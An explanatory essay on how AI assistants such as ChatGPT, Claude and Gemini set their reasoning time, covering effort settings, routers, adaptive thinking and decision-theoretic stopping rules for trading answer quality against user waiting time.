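# Should AI assistants decide for themselves how long to think?

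## How an assistant's thinking time is set

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model, a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Current models can either give a direct answer or first write out some working for themselves, in what are called reasoning tokens, and then reply. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, defines a reasoning model as one that writes this kind of intermediate trace, and warns against taking the word "reasoning" literally. The same caution applies to "thinking", the word the companies prefer.

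Thinking longer can improve a model's answer to a hard question, but it also makes the user wait. Increasingly, the model itself decides how long to think on each request, usually without being told whether the user would prefer a quick answer or a careful one.

### What reasoning tokens do and what they cost

Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page for developers who build on Claude, gives the example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. In a direct answer, the model has to produce the right number on the first try. With reasoning tokens, it can write that 1071 is twice 462 with 147 left over, then that 462 is three times 147 with 21 left over, then that 147 is exactly seven times 21, so the answer is 21. Each step is easy given the one before, and the model can use each remainder once it has written it down because a language model takes in its own earlier output as it writes.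 Reasoning tokens also let it check a result or drop an approach that isn't working, which matters more for a proof or an obscure software bug than for simple arithmetic.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says its models use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. OpenAI withholds the text of these tokens from developers, and Anthropic returns a summary at most, but both companies charge for them at the rate for ordinary output. In a billing example on OpenAI's developer forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, a model uses 3,000 reasoning tokens before giving a 300-token answer, so the developer pays for about 3,300. Anthropic charges developers $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, one of its newest models. At that price, the whole response would cost about 13 cents, of which the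 300 tokens the user reads would account for just over one cent.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks models, found that the previous version, Fable 5.1, wrote about 69 tokens a second at best. At that speed, 3,000 reasoning tokens delay the first word of the answer by about 43 seconds. Claude app users don't pay per token, but according to Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*, higher settings use up their usage limits faster.

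### Two requests, from message to answer

A TechRadar writer, explaining when to use each ChatGPT mode, gives two example questions: "What is the average flight speed of a jumbo jet?" and "Given the current state of the market, how long will RAM prices stay high?" Suppose a user asks both questions to an assistant running on Claude Opus 5.5, another of Anthropic's current models, without changing any settings.

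In each case the assistant sends the model the user's message, any earlier conversation, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and an effort level, a setting for how much to reason. Here the level is medium, the default for Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that the company's servers write the level into the prompt as text. The model uses the whole prompt to estimate how complex the request is and whether reasoning would improve the answer.

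If a user asks how fast a jumbo jet flies, the assistant will probably answer without thinking first, and the user will be reading "around 900 kilometers an hour" within a few seconds. Little can shorten that wait. Even at low effort, Fable 5.1 took 2.27 seconds to produce the first token of an answer when Artificial Analysis timed it.

The model has no stored answer to the RAM question, so it is likely to begin with reasoning tokens about what drives memory prices and which facts it lacks. If the assistant has a search tool, the model can run a search, read the results, and reason again before searching further. Most of the reasoning tends to come at the start, and steps that only process a search result may involve none. Meanwhile, the Claude app shows the user a "Thinking" indicator with a running timer. The reply may be a small part of what the model wrote. In a sample usage record from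 Anthropic, 312 of 348 output tokens went to reasoning, which leaves about 36 for the reply. Google's *Gemini thinking* gives a sample record for a logic puzzle with a smaller share of reasoning, 297 tokens against 171 for the answer.

### The user, the developer, the router and the model

Four parties can fix the amount of reasoning, and several of them often act on the same request.

The user can set the thinking time by picking a mode. ChatGPT has had a slider for this since August 2026. As of early December, its positions are Instant, Medium, High, Extra High and Pro, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. On accounts that have the newest model, GPT-6.2, it handles every position below Pro. Plus subscribers can go only as far as High, and free users have a single Think button for harder questions. The Claude app has a menu of effort levels next to the send button.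 Google added Low, Medium and High thinking levels to its Gemini app in October, according to GadgetBond's *Google rolls out three new thinking levels to Gemini* (2026).

A user can also ask for more or less thinking in the message itself. Adding "Please think hard before responding." encourages Claude to reason on that turn. Asking for less thinking is less reliable. In Anthropic's tests, "Answer directly without deliberating." did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above. A user who asks for a quick answer may therefore still have to wait, and would do better to use the menu.

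Developers who build products on a model set its effort level in their software. Anthropic documents five levels. In the table below, the middle column follows *Steering thinking*, and the suggested uses come from Anthropic's *Effort*.

| Effort level | How the model reasons | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| low | As little as possible; skips reasoning on simple tasks | Simple jobs where speed and cost matter most |
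| medium | Moderately; may skip reasoning on simple queries | Multistep tasks that must balance speed, cost and performance |
| high | On most requests that benefit, and deeply on complex ones | Complex reasoning, difficult coding problems |
| xhigh | More readily and more deeply than at high | Coding and other long tasks that run for over 30 minutes |
| max | Most readily and most deeply, with no limit on length | Tasks that need the deepest possible reasoning |

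If a developer doesn't set an effort level, most Claude models default to high, while Opus 5.5 and the small, fast Haiku 5.5 default to medium. Anthropic describes effort as a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget, and the model will still reason at low effort if a problem is hard enough. The same level can also produce different amounts of thinking on different models, as it does on Sonnet 5.5 and its predecessor, Sonnet 5. Returns shrink at the top of the scale. On Fable 5.2, max is slower and more expensive than xhigh, often for only a small gain.

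The effort level affects Claude's tool use as well as its reasoning before the answer. At lower levels Claude makes fewer tool calls, so it looks fewer things up. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, a file Claude skipped or a test it didn't run is a sign that the effort level was too low, according to the company's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*.

Developers can also cap the total number of tokens, but this is a crude control because the cap covers the reasoning and the answer together. OpenAI warns that a model can reach the cap before writing anything visible, in which case the developer pays for a response with no answer.

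OpenAI and Google offer developers similar settings under other names. With all of these settings, the developer tends to choose a level early, for a whole application or at least a whole conversation, and for people the developer has never met. On the Claude platform, developers also have a financial reason not to change the level partway through a conversation, because doing so can invalidate the stored copy of the earlier text, which they then pay to have processed again. Several of the newest Claude models avoid this by letting developers change the effort for a single message.

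A router is a separate system that sends each request to either a fast model or a reasoning model, so neither the user nor the developer makes the choice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, from June 2026, has the clearest description of one. When a user selected Instant, ChatGPT could still pass a complex request to the Thinking model, unless the user had turned that off in settings. OpenAI has since scaled back this routing, and the web version of ChatGPT no longer offers the setting for automatic extra thinking on the Plus and Pro plans, though Business customers still have it. Google's app appears to have moved toward routing. Jalloh (2026), in *Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini All Shipped New Features Nobody Announced*, lists an Auto option in Gemini's mode picker, alongside modes that run on different models.

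The model can also set its own thinking time. In what Anthropic calls adaptive thinking, the model decides for each request whether to reason and how much. Adaptive thinking is easy to confuse with routing, and for a while ChatGPT had both. According to Willison's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, in November 2025 GPT-5.1 Instant could decide when to think, GPT-5.1 Thinking could decide how hard to think, and GPT-5.1 Auto decided which of the two should get the question. Willison found this more confusing than the previous system.

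All three companies now build some version of adaptive thinking into their models. Gemini adjusts its reasoning to the complexity of the request by default, and OpenAI's models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks at every effort level. Other parties' settings are now closer to advice. Developers cannot switch thinking off on Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, because the platform rejects the request with an error. Although thinking is "always on" for these models, they may still skip it on questions they treat as simple, and no effort level, including max, guarantees that they will reason. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 also rejects requests that set the effort to "none". Some smaller models give developers more control. Haiku 5.5 can run with thinking off at high effort or below, but only through the developer platform, not the Claude app.

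How a model comes to respond to these levels at all is a matter of training.

### Getting the amount wrong

A model can think for too long or too little. *Overthinking* is reasoning that does not improve the answer or makes it worse, as when a model writes two thousand tokens to confirm that Canberra is the capital of Australia. *Underthinking* is stopping when more reasoning would have corrected the answer. For example, a model asked how many days separate February 28 and March 2, 2028 might say two because it didn't check whether 2028 is a leap year.

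Models can think too long or too little at real effort settings, according to a post by Anthropic's Lance Martin quoted in *Effort is not a difficulty setting* (Saxton, 2026). When effort is too high, the model keeps deliberating after it has run out of evidence, and the answer can get worse. When effort is too low, it stops before it has enough evidence. Saxton then ran a small test of overthinking that wastes time without harming the answer. One mid-tier model attempted a coding task with eight planted faults and a set of ten mathematics and counting problems, three times each at low, medium and high effort. All eighteen runs got full marks, but high effort took about 50 percent longer than low effort on the code and about a third longer on the problems. Saxton points out that both tasks were small enough for the model to manage at low effort, so the test could not have shown where extra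 effort helps.

To avoid both errors, a model needs to estimate whether its first answer is good enough. *Calibration* is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often its answers are right. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred answers with 80 percent confidence in each, about eighty should be correct. A badly calibrated model will stop early on questions it has got wrong, or keep working on ones it has got right.

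Some questions have no good answer, however long the assistant thinks. *Abstention* means declining to answer, or saying that the answer is unknown or the question unanswerable. For example, a user might ask what a stranger in a photograph had for breakfast, and the assistant might reply that it cannot tell.

### What the model does not know

When the model chooses how long to think, it lacks two facts that would make the choice easy. One is how hard the task is. Google's sample prompts include a request for the sum of the first 50 prime numbers. The request is one short line, but working out the answer means finding fifty primes and adding them up. If the total was in the model's training data, answering may take almost no work. The wording gives little sign of which case applies. Often the only way to find out how hard a problem is, is to start working on it, and by then the user is already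 waiting.

The other missing fact is how much the user minds waiting. The TechRadar writer admits to looking at something else when the wait exceeds ten seconds, and would choose Thinking for the RAM question only with time to spare. At Fable 5.1's speed, ten seconds is enough for roughly 690 reasoning tokens. Someone else could send the same question, go and make lunch, and be glad of ten thousand. The message doesn't show how much either user loses by each second of waiting. When Anthropic and Google explain how their models decide, they mention the complexity of the request but not the user's hurry. Unless a setting or a remark in the prompt supplies that information, the model has to choose a thinking time without it.

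## When extra thinking is worth the wait

Suppose an assistant knew how much a wrong answer would harm its user, and how much each second of waiting would. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, then gives a fairly simple rule: the assistant should keep thinking as long as the expected improvement in the answer outweighs the harm from the delay. Researchers developed this rule decades before language models, for chess programs and medical advice systems, where a longer calculation would nearly always help a little but somebody was waiting for the result.

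By 1952, the statistician I. J. Good was writing about the time and effort that reasoning takes. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) recounts his distinction between Type I rationality, which means following the axioms of decision theory however much time and effort the reasoning takes, and Type II rationality, which takes that time and effort into account. In 1968, Good proposed using Type II rationality to control a chess program's search. According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), J. E. Matheson independently had the same idea that year, treating a calculation like any other information that a decision maker might spend resources to get.

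### The stopping rule

Let *V* be the value of a correct answer over a wrong one, *p(t)* the probability that the answer is right after *t* seconds, and *c* the time cost, meaning what the user loses for each second of waiting. The best time to answer is the *t* that maximizes

*V* × *p(t)* − *c* × *t*

Extra thinking is worth the wait until one more second would improve the answer only enough to make up for the added delay. After that, the answer may keep improving, but by too little to justify making the user wait longer.

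*Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1987) gives the example of a patient in intensive care who is gasping for breath. A computer is estimating the probability that the patient has a certain condition, and the estimate gets more precise the longer the program runs. A physician has told the system in advance how quickly a recommendation loses value in such a case. When this loss is taken into account, the value of the result rises to a peak and then falls, even though its precision is still increasing. Horvitz then adds a second method that improves faster at first but does less well in the long run. The slower method is the better choice until the patient shows signs of poor oxygenation. Delay then reduces the value of a result more, so the quicker method becomes the better choice.

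Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, suppose that the value of an answer approaches 1 along the curve 1 − e^(−*kt*), where *t* is thinking time and *k* is the speed of improvement. If waiting reduces that value by *c* per second, the best thinking time is ln(*k*/*c*)/*k*, when the marginal gain equals *c*. With *k* at 0.1 and *c* at 0.04, the best time is 9.16 seconds. If *c* doubles to 0.08, the best time drops to 2.23 seconds, and the net value of the answer, after subtracting the loss from waiting, drops from 0.23 to 0.02. Once *c* reaches 0.1, the system should answer at once. An assistant has to guess how much of a hurry the user is in, and in this example a guess that is off by a factor of two changes the thinking time by a factor of about four.

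Treating every second of delay as equally harmful is a simplification. For someone with a train to catch, waiting may do little harm until the train leaves, after which the answer may be useless. Horvitz and Breese's method allows the harm to grow unevenly, as long as it keeps growing with time.

### Two seconds or forty

Suppose an assistant can answer a question in 2 seconds and be right 80 percent of the time, or in 40 seconds and be right 92 percent of the time. If the user does nothing else while waiting, each second of waiting takes one second of the user's time, so *c* is 1. The longer answer takes 38 extra seconds and prevents an error in 12 cases out of 100. It breaks even when an error loses the user 38/0.12 seconds, or about 317.

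If a wrong answer would waste five minutes, thinking saves 0.12 × 300 = 36 seconds on average but takes 38 seconds, so the user would be slightly better off with the quick answer. If a wrong answer would waste half an hour, thinking saves 216 seconds on average and still takes 38, for a net gain of almost three minutes per question.

The break-even point also depends on how much of the waiting time the user loses. A user who answers email in the meantime, and so loses only a quarter of a second for each second of waiting, should prefer the slow answer whenever an error would waste more than about 79 seconds of their time.

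The quick answer in the five-minute case will still be wrong one time in five, and none of those errors shows that the assistant should have thought for longer. The philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar point about people in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (2022), using a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much is the ball? Many intelligent people say ten cents, but the answer is five. Thorstad calls their belief irrational but argues that their decision to trust a shortcut may have been rational, because anyone who checked every shortcut would spend far too long checking. An assistant's thinking time should likewise be judged over many questions of the same kind.

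### Why difficulty is the wrong trigger

The formula depends on how much longer thinking raises the chance of a right answer, which can be very little for both very easy and very hard questions. It does not include difficulty itself, although thinking longer about harder questions seems natural and is roughly what the companies say their models do. The table varies the accuracy but keeps the 2-second and 40-second answers and the idle user. Apart from the example above, the figures are invented.

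| Question | Right after 2 seconds | Right after 40 seconds | Thinking pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 99% | 99.5% | about 2 hours 7 minutes |
| The example above | 80% | 92% | about 5 minutes |
| Hard but within reach | 40% | 85% | about 1 minute 24 seconds |
| Nearly hopeless | 3% | 4% | about 1 hour 3 minutes |

If a model thought longest about the hardest questions, its users would spend most of their waiting time on questions in the bottom row. Users may be better off if the model declines to answer those questions.

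Even when more thinking would sharpen an estimate, it is worth nothing if the user would do the same thing either way. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman describe a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. Her doctors must decide whether to put her on a ventilator. If they use it when she doesn't need it, she may be hard to wean off it and could catch pneumonia. If she does need it and they hold back, her heart may stop. Above some probability of respiratory failure, the ventilator is the better choice. Calculating her exact probability can take a very long time, because the work may grow exponentially with the number of symptoms and possible causes. But if a rough estimate is already far above the threshold, and further work is unlikely to bring it below, the doctors can act on it.

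Thinking can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. He and Feng (2026), in *When to Think Deeply*, paired a small model that answered mathematics problems directly with a slower one of similar size that reasoned first. A third program, the controller, estimated how much the slow model would improve each quick answer and how much extra computation that would take. It sent 410 of 5,000 test problems to the slow model, and accuracy rose from 47.90 to 48.92 percent. The published figures imply that the slow model corrected about 111 wrong answers and replaced about 60 right ones with wrong ones. When He and Feng sent the same number of problems at random, accuracy fell to 46.76 percent. They also tried sending the problems on which the quick model was least confident, the closest their test comes to selecting by difficulty. That produced a net gain of 16 correct answers, against 51 for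 the controller. The models and the gains are small, but the comparison shows why a controller should estimate whether more thinking is likely to improve a particular answer.

Hanna and Corrado (2025) prove a related result in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* They treat a thought as an action that earns no reward and changes nothing in the outside world, so it is useful only if it leads to a better action later. If delayed rewards are discounted at all, an agent that already had the best response to every situation would never think. Thinking helps only when the agent could work out a better response than its immediate one.

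### Settling for good enough

In 1955, the economist Herbert Simon suggested a way to decide when to stop that needs much less information. His approach, *satisficing*, means choosing the first option that is good enough. Thorstad's example is someone looking for a hotel room under $150, within five miles of a conference, with at least three stars and a continental breakfast. The satisficer looks at rooms one at a time and books the first that meets all four conditions, even if a much better one is next on the list.

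An assistant could satisfice by thinking until it was, say, 90 percent confident and then answering. It wouldn't need to predict what another ten seconds of thinking would bring. But a fixed bar ignores the stakes, so the assistant would treat a five-minute mistake and a half-hour mistake alike. On hopeless questions, its confidence would never reach the bar, so it would think longest where thinking helps least. Simon's followers can reply that a sensible satisficer lowers its standards when the search goes badly. That is true, but to know when to lower them, the assistant needs to estimate whether further thinking will help, which satisficing was supposed to avoid.

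### Deciding how long to decide

An obvious objection is that estimating the gain from more thinking itself takes thinking. The assistant would have to decide how long to spend on that estimate, which would take time as well, and so on without end.

Thorstad illustrates the regress with a person deciding how much to save for retirement. The person can pick an amount, or first choose a method for picking one. Choosing well between methods requires a further method, and each added step has the same justification as the one before. It is then unclear which problem the person faces and whether it has a rational solution. The regress is as serious in engineering. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) explains that finding the best sequence of computations is intractable, and that controlling that search would require another reasoner.

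Some theorists have tried to follow the regress through infinitely many levels and prove that the problems converge to a limit. Thorstad doubts that such infinite hierarchies are very relevant to agents who are short of time. Jon Elster proposed in 1983 that at some level people should stop deliberating and settle for a satisfactory choice. Thorstad replies that deciding what counts as satisfactory can take deliberation too. Thorstad instead judges each level separately. People face only the levels at which they can do something, usually the first few, and they should probably do no twelfth-order deliberation.

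For someone building an assistant, the most useful reply is that deciding how long to think can take very little time. Horvitz acknowledged the problem of "infinite analytical regress" in a 1987 footnote, and answered that designers would have to limit the effort a system spends on planning its own reasoning. Horvitz and Breese add the time spent deciding to their formula as a small constant. In their 9.16-second example, it is a hundredth of a second, roughly the time Claude Fable 5.1 takes to write one token. A system that always applies the same quick formula avoids the regress because it doesn't have to decide how long to spend applying it.

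Long deliberation about whether to think is also seldom worthwhile, provided the model has a reasonable idea of how much accuracy it would gain. If an error in the 2-second and 40-second example wasted 330 seconds, thinking would save less than 2 seconds on average, so a model that chose wrongly would lose almost nothing. If an error wasted half an hour, the choice would matter much more, but even a rough estimate would get it right.

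Designers can also train a system in advance to recognize when to stop, so that most of the work of deciding is done before the system is used. In *Learning to Select Computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018) tested a learned method on three kinds of problem, including deciding when to stop computing. It performed near-optimally on all three, and in an emergency-management scenario it was still useful after they accounted for the computation needed to run it.

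### Looking one step ahead

A system can also make the decision with little computation by considering only the next bit of thinking. Horvitz and Rutledge (1991), in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, compare acting now with acting after one more fixed increment of computation. If the increment has no positive value, the system stops and acts. They call this a *myopic* analysis.

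The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald used the same shortcut in a game-playing program. In their theory, the *value of computation* is the improvement a calculation is expected to bring to the final decision, minus a penalty for the resources it uses. Strictly, as Callaway and colleagues define it, this also includes the improvements and penalties from the best calculations that could follow. To avoid working all of those out, Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, valued each step of a search as if it would be the last. They showed that this assumption doesn't hold in general, but their program still soundly beat a standard search method at the board game Othello while examining significantly fewer positions.

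A model that looks only one step ahead can stop too early because, as Hay and colleagues explain, it often takes more than one computation to change one's mind. Suppose that in the earlier example accuracy stays at 80 percent for the first 20 seconds, while the model sets up the problem, and only reaches 92 percent at 40. A model that looked 18 seconds ahead would predict no improvement from the longer wait, and would answer after 2 seconds. If an error costs half an hour, the user loses the three minutes that thinking would have saved on average. Horvitz and Breese similarly warn that stopping when the marginal gain equals the marginal cost is sure to find the best time only when the gains shrink steadily. Otherwise the system may have to compare several possible stopping times.

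Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the myopic rule favors continuing, so does the optimal rule. The myopic rule can stop too early, but not if it would also stop at every point the reasoning could reach from there.

They also offer a better approximation, the *blinkered* policy, which looks any number of steps ahead but considers only one option at a time. In a simulated choice among 25 options, it clearly beat all the other methods they tried. The myopic rule soon got stuck because no single computation could change its choice. An assistant could similarly compare answering immediately with thinking for, say, 10, 20 or 40 seconds, rather than with thinking for only the next few tokens.

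Hay and colleagues also prove a limit on computation, which addresses the opposite worry, that a model looking further ahead will always find some reason to go on. Under the best policy, the average number of steps cannot exceed the value of knowing the answer for certain divided by the value lost with each step. If a quick answer is right 80 percent of the time and an error wastes five minutes, certainty is worth 0.2 × 300 = 60 seconds, so the assistant should think for no more than a minute on average.

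Thinking can still take longer than expected in individual cases. In one of their examples, the evidence for two options sometimes cancels out and leaves the decision maker where it began. The time already spent can't be recovered, so if thinking was worthwhile at the start, it still is. In principle this can happen repeatedly, though longer runs are increasingly unlikely. However, the example assumes that the decision maker knows in advance how informative each step will be. An assistant usually doesn't, so a long stretch without progress is also evidence that more thinking may not resolve the question.

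## Inferring whether a user wants speed or accuracy

The stopping rule depends on how much a delay or a wrong answer would hurt the user, and most messages state neither. An assistant can estimate both by starting with how much they usually hurt people who ask that sort of question, then adjusting for what this user's wording and situation reveal.

### One question from two kinds of user

Consider again the question that an assistant can answer in 2 seconds with 80 percent accuracy or in 40 seconds with 92 percent. Suppose 70 percent of the people who ask it would lose a minute to a wrong answer, perhaps because they are settling a bet. The other 30 percent would lose half an hour, perhaps because they are about to drive across town for a part. All of them sit and wait for the answer, and the assistant cannot tell which group a person is in.

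An error loses these users an average of 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 1,800 = 582 seconds. That is well above the break-even point of 317, so the assistant should think. Thinking takes 38 seconds and saves an average of 70, a net gain of 32 seconds per question. But seven in ten users would be better off with the direct answer, because thinking saves them only about 7 seconds on average. The overall gain comes from the other three in ten, who lose half an hour when the assistant makes an error.

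Suppose the message begins with "Quick question", a phrase that 60 percent of the low-stakes users write and 10 percent of the high-stakes users. Out of 1,000 people, 420 low-stakes users and 30 high-stakes users will write it. The chance that the sender is a high-stakes user is then 30 in 450, or about 7 percent, and the average loss from an error falls to 176 seconds. Thinking would save 21 seconds but take 38, so answering directly is better.

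Leaving the phrase out is also evidence of what a user wants. Of the 550 people who don't write it, 270 are high-stakes users. This raises the average loss to 914 seconds, so thinking saves an average of 72 seconds per question, net of the wait.

An assistant that always thinks gains 32 seconds per question over one that always answers directly. Thinking unless it sees the phrase raises the gain to 39 seconds, and knowing each user's stakes for certain would raise it to 53. The one imperfect cue therefore adds 7 seconds to the gain from always thinking, about a third of the 21 that perfect knowledge would add.

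The assistant should think longer once the chance that the user has a lot at stake reaches about 15 percent. This threshold is higher when people are in a hurry. For example, it rises to 33 percent if a colleague is also waiting, because each second of delay then wastes two seconds of people's time. In that case, the assistant should answer directly unless something suggests that the stakes are higher than usual.

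### Explicit and implicit cues

Users more or less say what they want when they give explicit cues, such as "quick question" or "think hard." With implicit cues, an assistant has to guess from features of the request or the setting.

Some implicit cues indicate how much harm an error could do. A question about a drug dose has higher stakes than one about which film to watch. It also matters whether a mistake can be undone, since a user can rewrite a clumsy draft but can't unsend an email. The user's ability to check the answer matters too. Someone who asks for a line of code can run it, so a mistake may waste only a few seconds. Someone who asks whether an expense is tax-deductible may have no quick way to check, and is more likely to rely on the assistant's answer.

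Other cues suggest how long a user is willing to wait, such as a deadline, a spoken question or a fast exchange of short messages. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *Don't Wait to Reply* that the gap between speakers in human conversation is commonly around 200 milliseconds and seldom longer than four seconds. They tested models in simulated medical consultations, where the model questions a patient and then makes a diagnosis. Accuracy peaked at around 400 reasoning tokens per turn, which took about four seconds, roughly the longest pause that people usually tolerate.

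Wang and colleagues also found a way to reduce the tradeoff between speed and accuracy. While the user is reading and typing, the model predicts several likely replies and starts reasoning about each. When the real reply arrives, the model keeps whatever reasoning from the closest prediction still applies. In the consultations, Qwen3.5-122B, one of the larger models they tested, made the right diagnosis 30.3 percent of the time when it answered directly. When it reasoned after each reply, accuracy rose to 48.1 percent, with an average wait of 3.25 seconds. Reasoning ahead cut the wait to 1.87 seconds, with accuracy at 48.5 percent. The savings were smaller when replies were harder to predict, and the method can't help with the first message of a conversation. The waits are simulated, assuming a speed of 100 tokens a second.

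A user can be in a hurry and also have a lot at stake. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), Anthropic's description of the values and behavior it intends for Claude, mentions a user who must fix some code or be fired. The example illustrates attention to a user's wellbeing, but it also shows why an assistant shouldn't treat every sign of stress as a request for speed. Even if each second of waiting were ten times as harmful as usual, the 40-second answer would be worthwhile for any error that did more harm than the loss of about 53 minutes of the user's time, and losing a job is far worse than that.

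### How models respond to the wording

Models react to signs of hurry, though often weakly. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) compares answers to the same questions with and without urgent wording. Nearly all the models wrote less when the prompt was urgent. Llama-70B, for example, went from 808 tokens to 754 on a set of very hard science questions and from 242 to 226 on school mathematics, with almost no change in accuracy. Reductions this small would do little for someone in a rush. At the 69 tokens a second that Artificial Analysis measured for Fable 5.1, the larger one would save less than a second.

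A deadline mentioned once may have even less effect. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), models negotiated with each other against the clock. They closed the fewest deals when they learned the time limit only at the start. They closed more when they were told the time remaining at every turn, and more still when every turn instead included a reminder to "act with urgency" that didn't mention the time remaining. The researchers conclude that the models struggle less with knowing the time than with turning time pressure into a suitable strategy. The experiment measured deals, not thinking time, but it suggests that an assistant told "my train leaves in ten minutes" in a first message may not act on it five messages later.

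Developers can influence when Claude thinks throughout a conversation by adding guidance to the system prompt. Anthropic suggests a passage explaining that thinking adds delay and is mainly for problems with several steps. It ends with "When in doubt, respond directly," which favors speed in uncertain cases. That instruction would be wrong in the example above, where an assistant with no cue should think, but right for a developer whose users nearly all have little to lose from a mistake.

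Anthropic warns that the effect can depend on the exact phrasing, and that discouraging thinking may lower quality on tasks that need it. It advises developers to lower the effort level first, and to run a sample of real requests with and without any new guidance before adopting it. Users can't run such a test. As described earlier, Claude also responds more reliably to "think hard" than to a request to answer directly. Users in a hurry may therefore gain less from saying so than users who ask for more thought.

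### The signals behind the GPT-5 router

In August 2025, OpenAI built a router for ChatGPT to infer whether a user wants speed or accuracy. The *GPT-5 system card* lists four inputs to the router: the type of conversation, the complexity of the request, whether it needs tools, and explicit intent, such as the words "think hard about this". Only the last is a direct statement of what the user wants. Complexity and the need for tools describe the task, while the type of conversation might hint at the stakes or the pace.

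OpenAI continuously trained the router on signals including when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and how often answers were correct. Each of these signals is incomplete. A user who switches to the reasoning model was probably dissatisfied with the fast answer, but a user who didn't notice a mistake won't switch. A preference between two responses may depend more on how they are written than on how long they took. Measuring correctness catches errors that users miss, but it doesn't account for the wait. A router trained on correctness alone would tend to choose the slower model whenever it was even slightly more accurate.

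Once users reached their usage limits, smaller versions of the fast and reasoning models handled their remaining questions, regardless of whether they wanted speed or accuracy. Fortune (2025) reported complaints about the router at launch, but it is hard to tell how much poor inference about users, rather than malfunction, was to blame.

In a more recent approach, called self-routing, the model reads a description of the task and picks its own effort level before starting work, without a separate router. The prompt in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) explains that longer thinking takes more money and time, and that it often determines whether the model succeeds on hard tasks but doesn't help on easy ones. It then tells the model to choose the lowest level that it believes will still solve the task. This is satisficing again, so it ignores the stakes. The instruction also doesn't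 cover how much a particular user minds waiting, though a developer could add that information in the template's space for describing the setting.

### What the companies tell their models to assume

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules on how their models should interpret users' unstated wishes. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, addresses speed most directly. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI counts merely generating tokens as a possible side effect, because it can use up the user's time and money. According to the spec, when the preferred balance of cost, speed and quality is unclear, the assistant should find out what it is if practical, and otherwise make reasonable assumptions that would be acceptable across the plausible cases.

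OpenAI also wants the assistant to consider context and, where available, the user's history. It should reply quickly when someone wants to chat or asks a simple factual question, and go into more detail on complicated or sensitive topics. Redundant text wastes users' time because they have to wait for it and then read it. But on challenging problems, OpenAI much prefers a good answer that follows visible working to a poor answer given directly.

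In Claude's constitution, Askell and Carlsmith tell the model to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means happy may want several to choose from, while someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed. Claude should also respect "background desiderata", standards that users hold but might not think to mention. These could plausibly include a tolerable wait, though Askell and Carlsmith don't give that example.

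Advice in both documents could go wrong with the two kinds of user. OpenAI's assistant should assume that people have goals like those of an average, reasonable person, and Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation of what they want. The most plausible sender of the 40-second question would lose a minute to an error. An assistant that considered only that person would answer directly, and its users would be worse off overall. OpenAI's test of whether an assumption is acceptable across the plausible cases is a better guide here, because it makes the assistant also consider the less likely, more vulnerable user.

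### Asking, offering and remembering

If the cues are weak, the assistant could ask. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz worked out when a program should ask, using LookOut, a Microsoft research system from the late 1990s. LookOut read each email that a user opened in Outlook and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It did nothing if the probability was below one threshold, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment if it was above a higher threshold, and asked the user if it was in between. Horvitz derived the thresholds from the value of each outcome, such as opening the calendar when the user didn't want it, or failing to open it when the user did.

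Horvitz points out that the thresholds change with circumstances. When a user is rushed, failing to provide a wanted service does more harm, so the program should act on weaker evidence. This reasoning suits LookOut because its service saved time. Extra thinking takes time, so when a user is rushed, an assistant has reason to require stronger evidence before thinking longer.

The same method works for the 2-second and 40-second answers. If reading and answering "Do you want this fast or carefully checked?" takes the user 20 seconds, asking is better than guessing when the chance of a high-stakes user is between about 11 and 35 percent. Without considering the wording, the chance is 30 percent, so asking is just worthwhile. Once the assistant takes the wording into account, the chance is either 7 or 49 percent, both outside that range, so it no longer needs to ask. If the user could reply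 with one tap in 5 seconds, asking would be better than guessing whenever the chance was between 3 and 84 percent.

An assistant could also give the quick answer at once and offer a longer one. This resembles one of Horvitz's twelve principles, that a program should do less but do it correctly when the user's goal is uncertain. When LookOut couldn't determine the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week and let the user choose. The table compares the options in average seconds gained or lost per question, relative to a direct answer with no offer. It assumes that everyone spends 2 seconds reading the offer, and that those who accept wait another 40.

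| What the assistant does | Wording not considered | "Quick question" | No such phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks for 40 seconds | +32 | −17 | +72 |
| Asks first | +33 | −8 | +67 |
| Answers, then offers more; all high-stakes users accept | +51 | +10 | +84 |
| Answers, then offers more; half of them accept | +24 | +4 | +41 |

If everyone with a lot to lose accepts the offer, making it is the best choice in every column. If only half do, it is still the best response to "quick question", but thinking first is better when the phrase is missing. How well the offer works therefore depends on whether people recognize when they need it. It also requires that nobody act on the first answer before the second arrives, so it doesn't suit an assistant that is about to send a payment.

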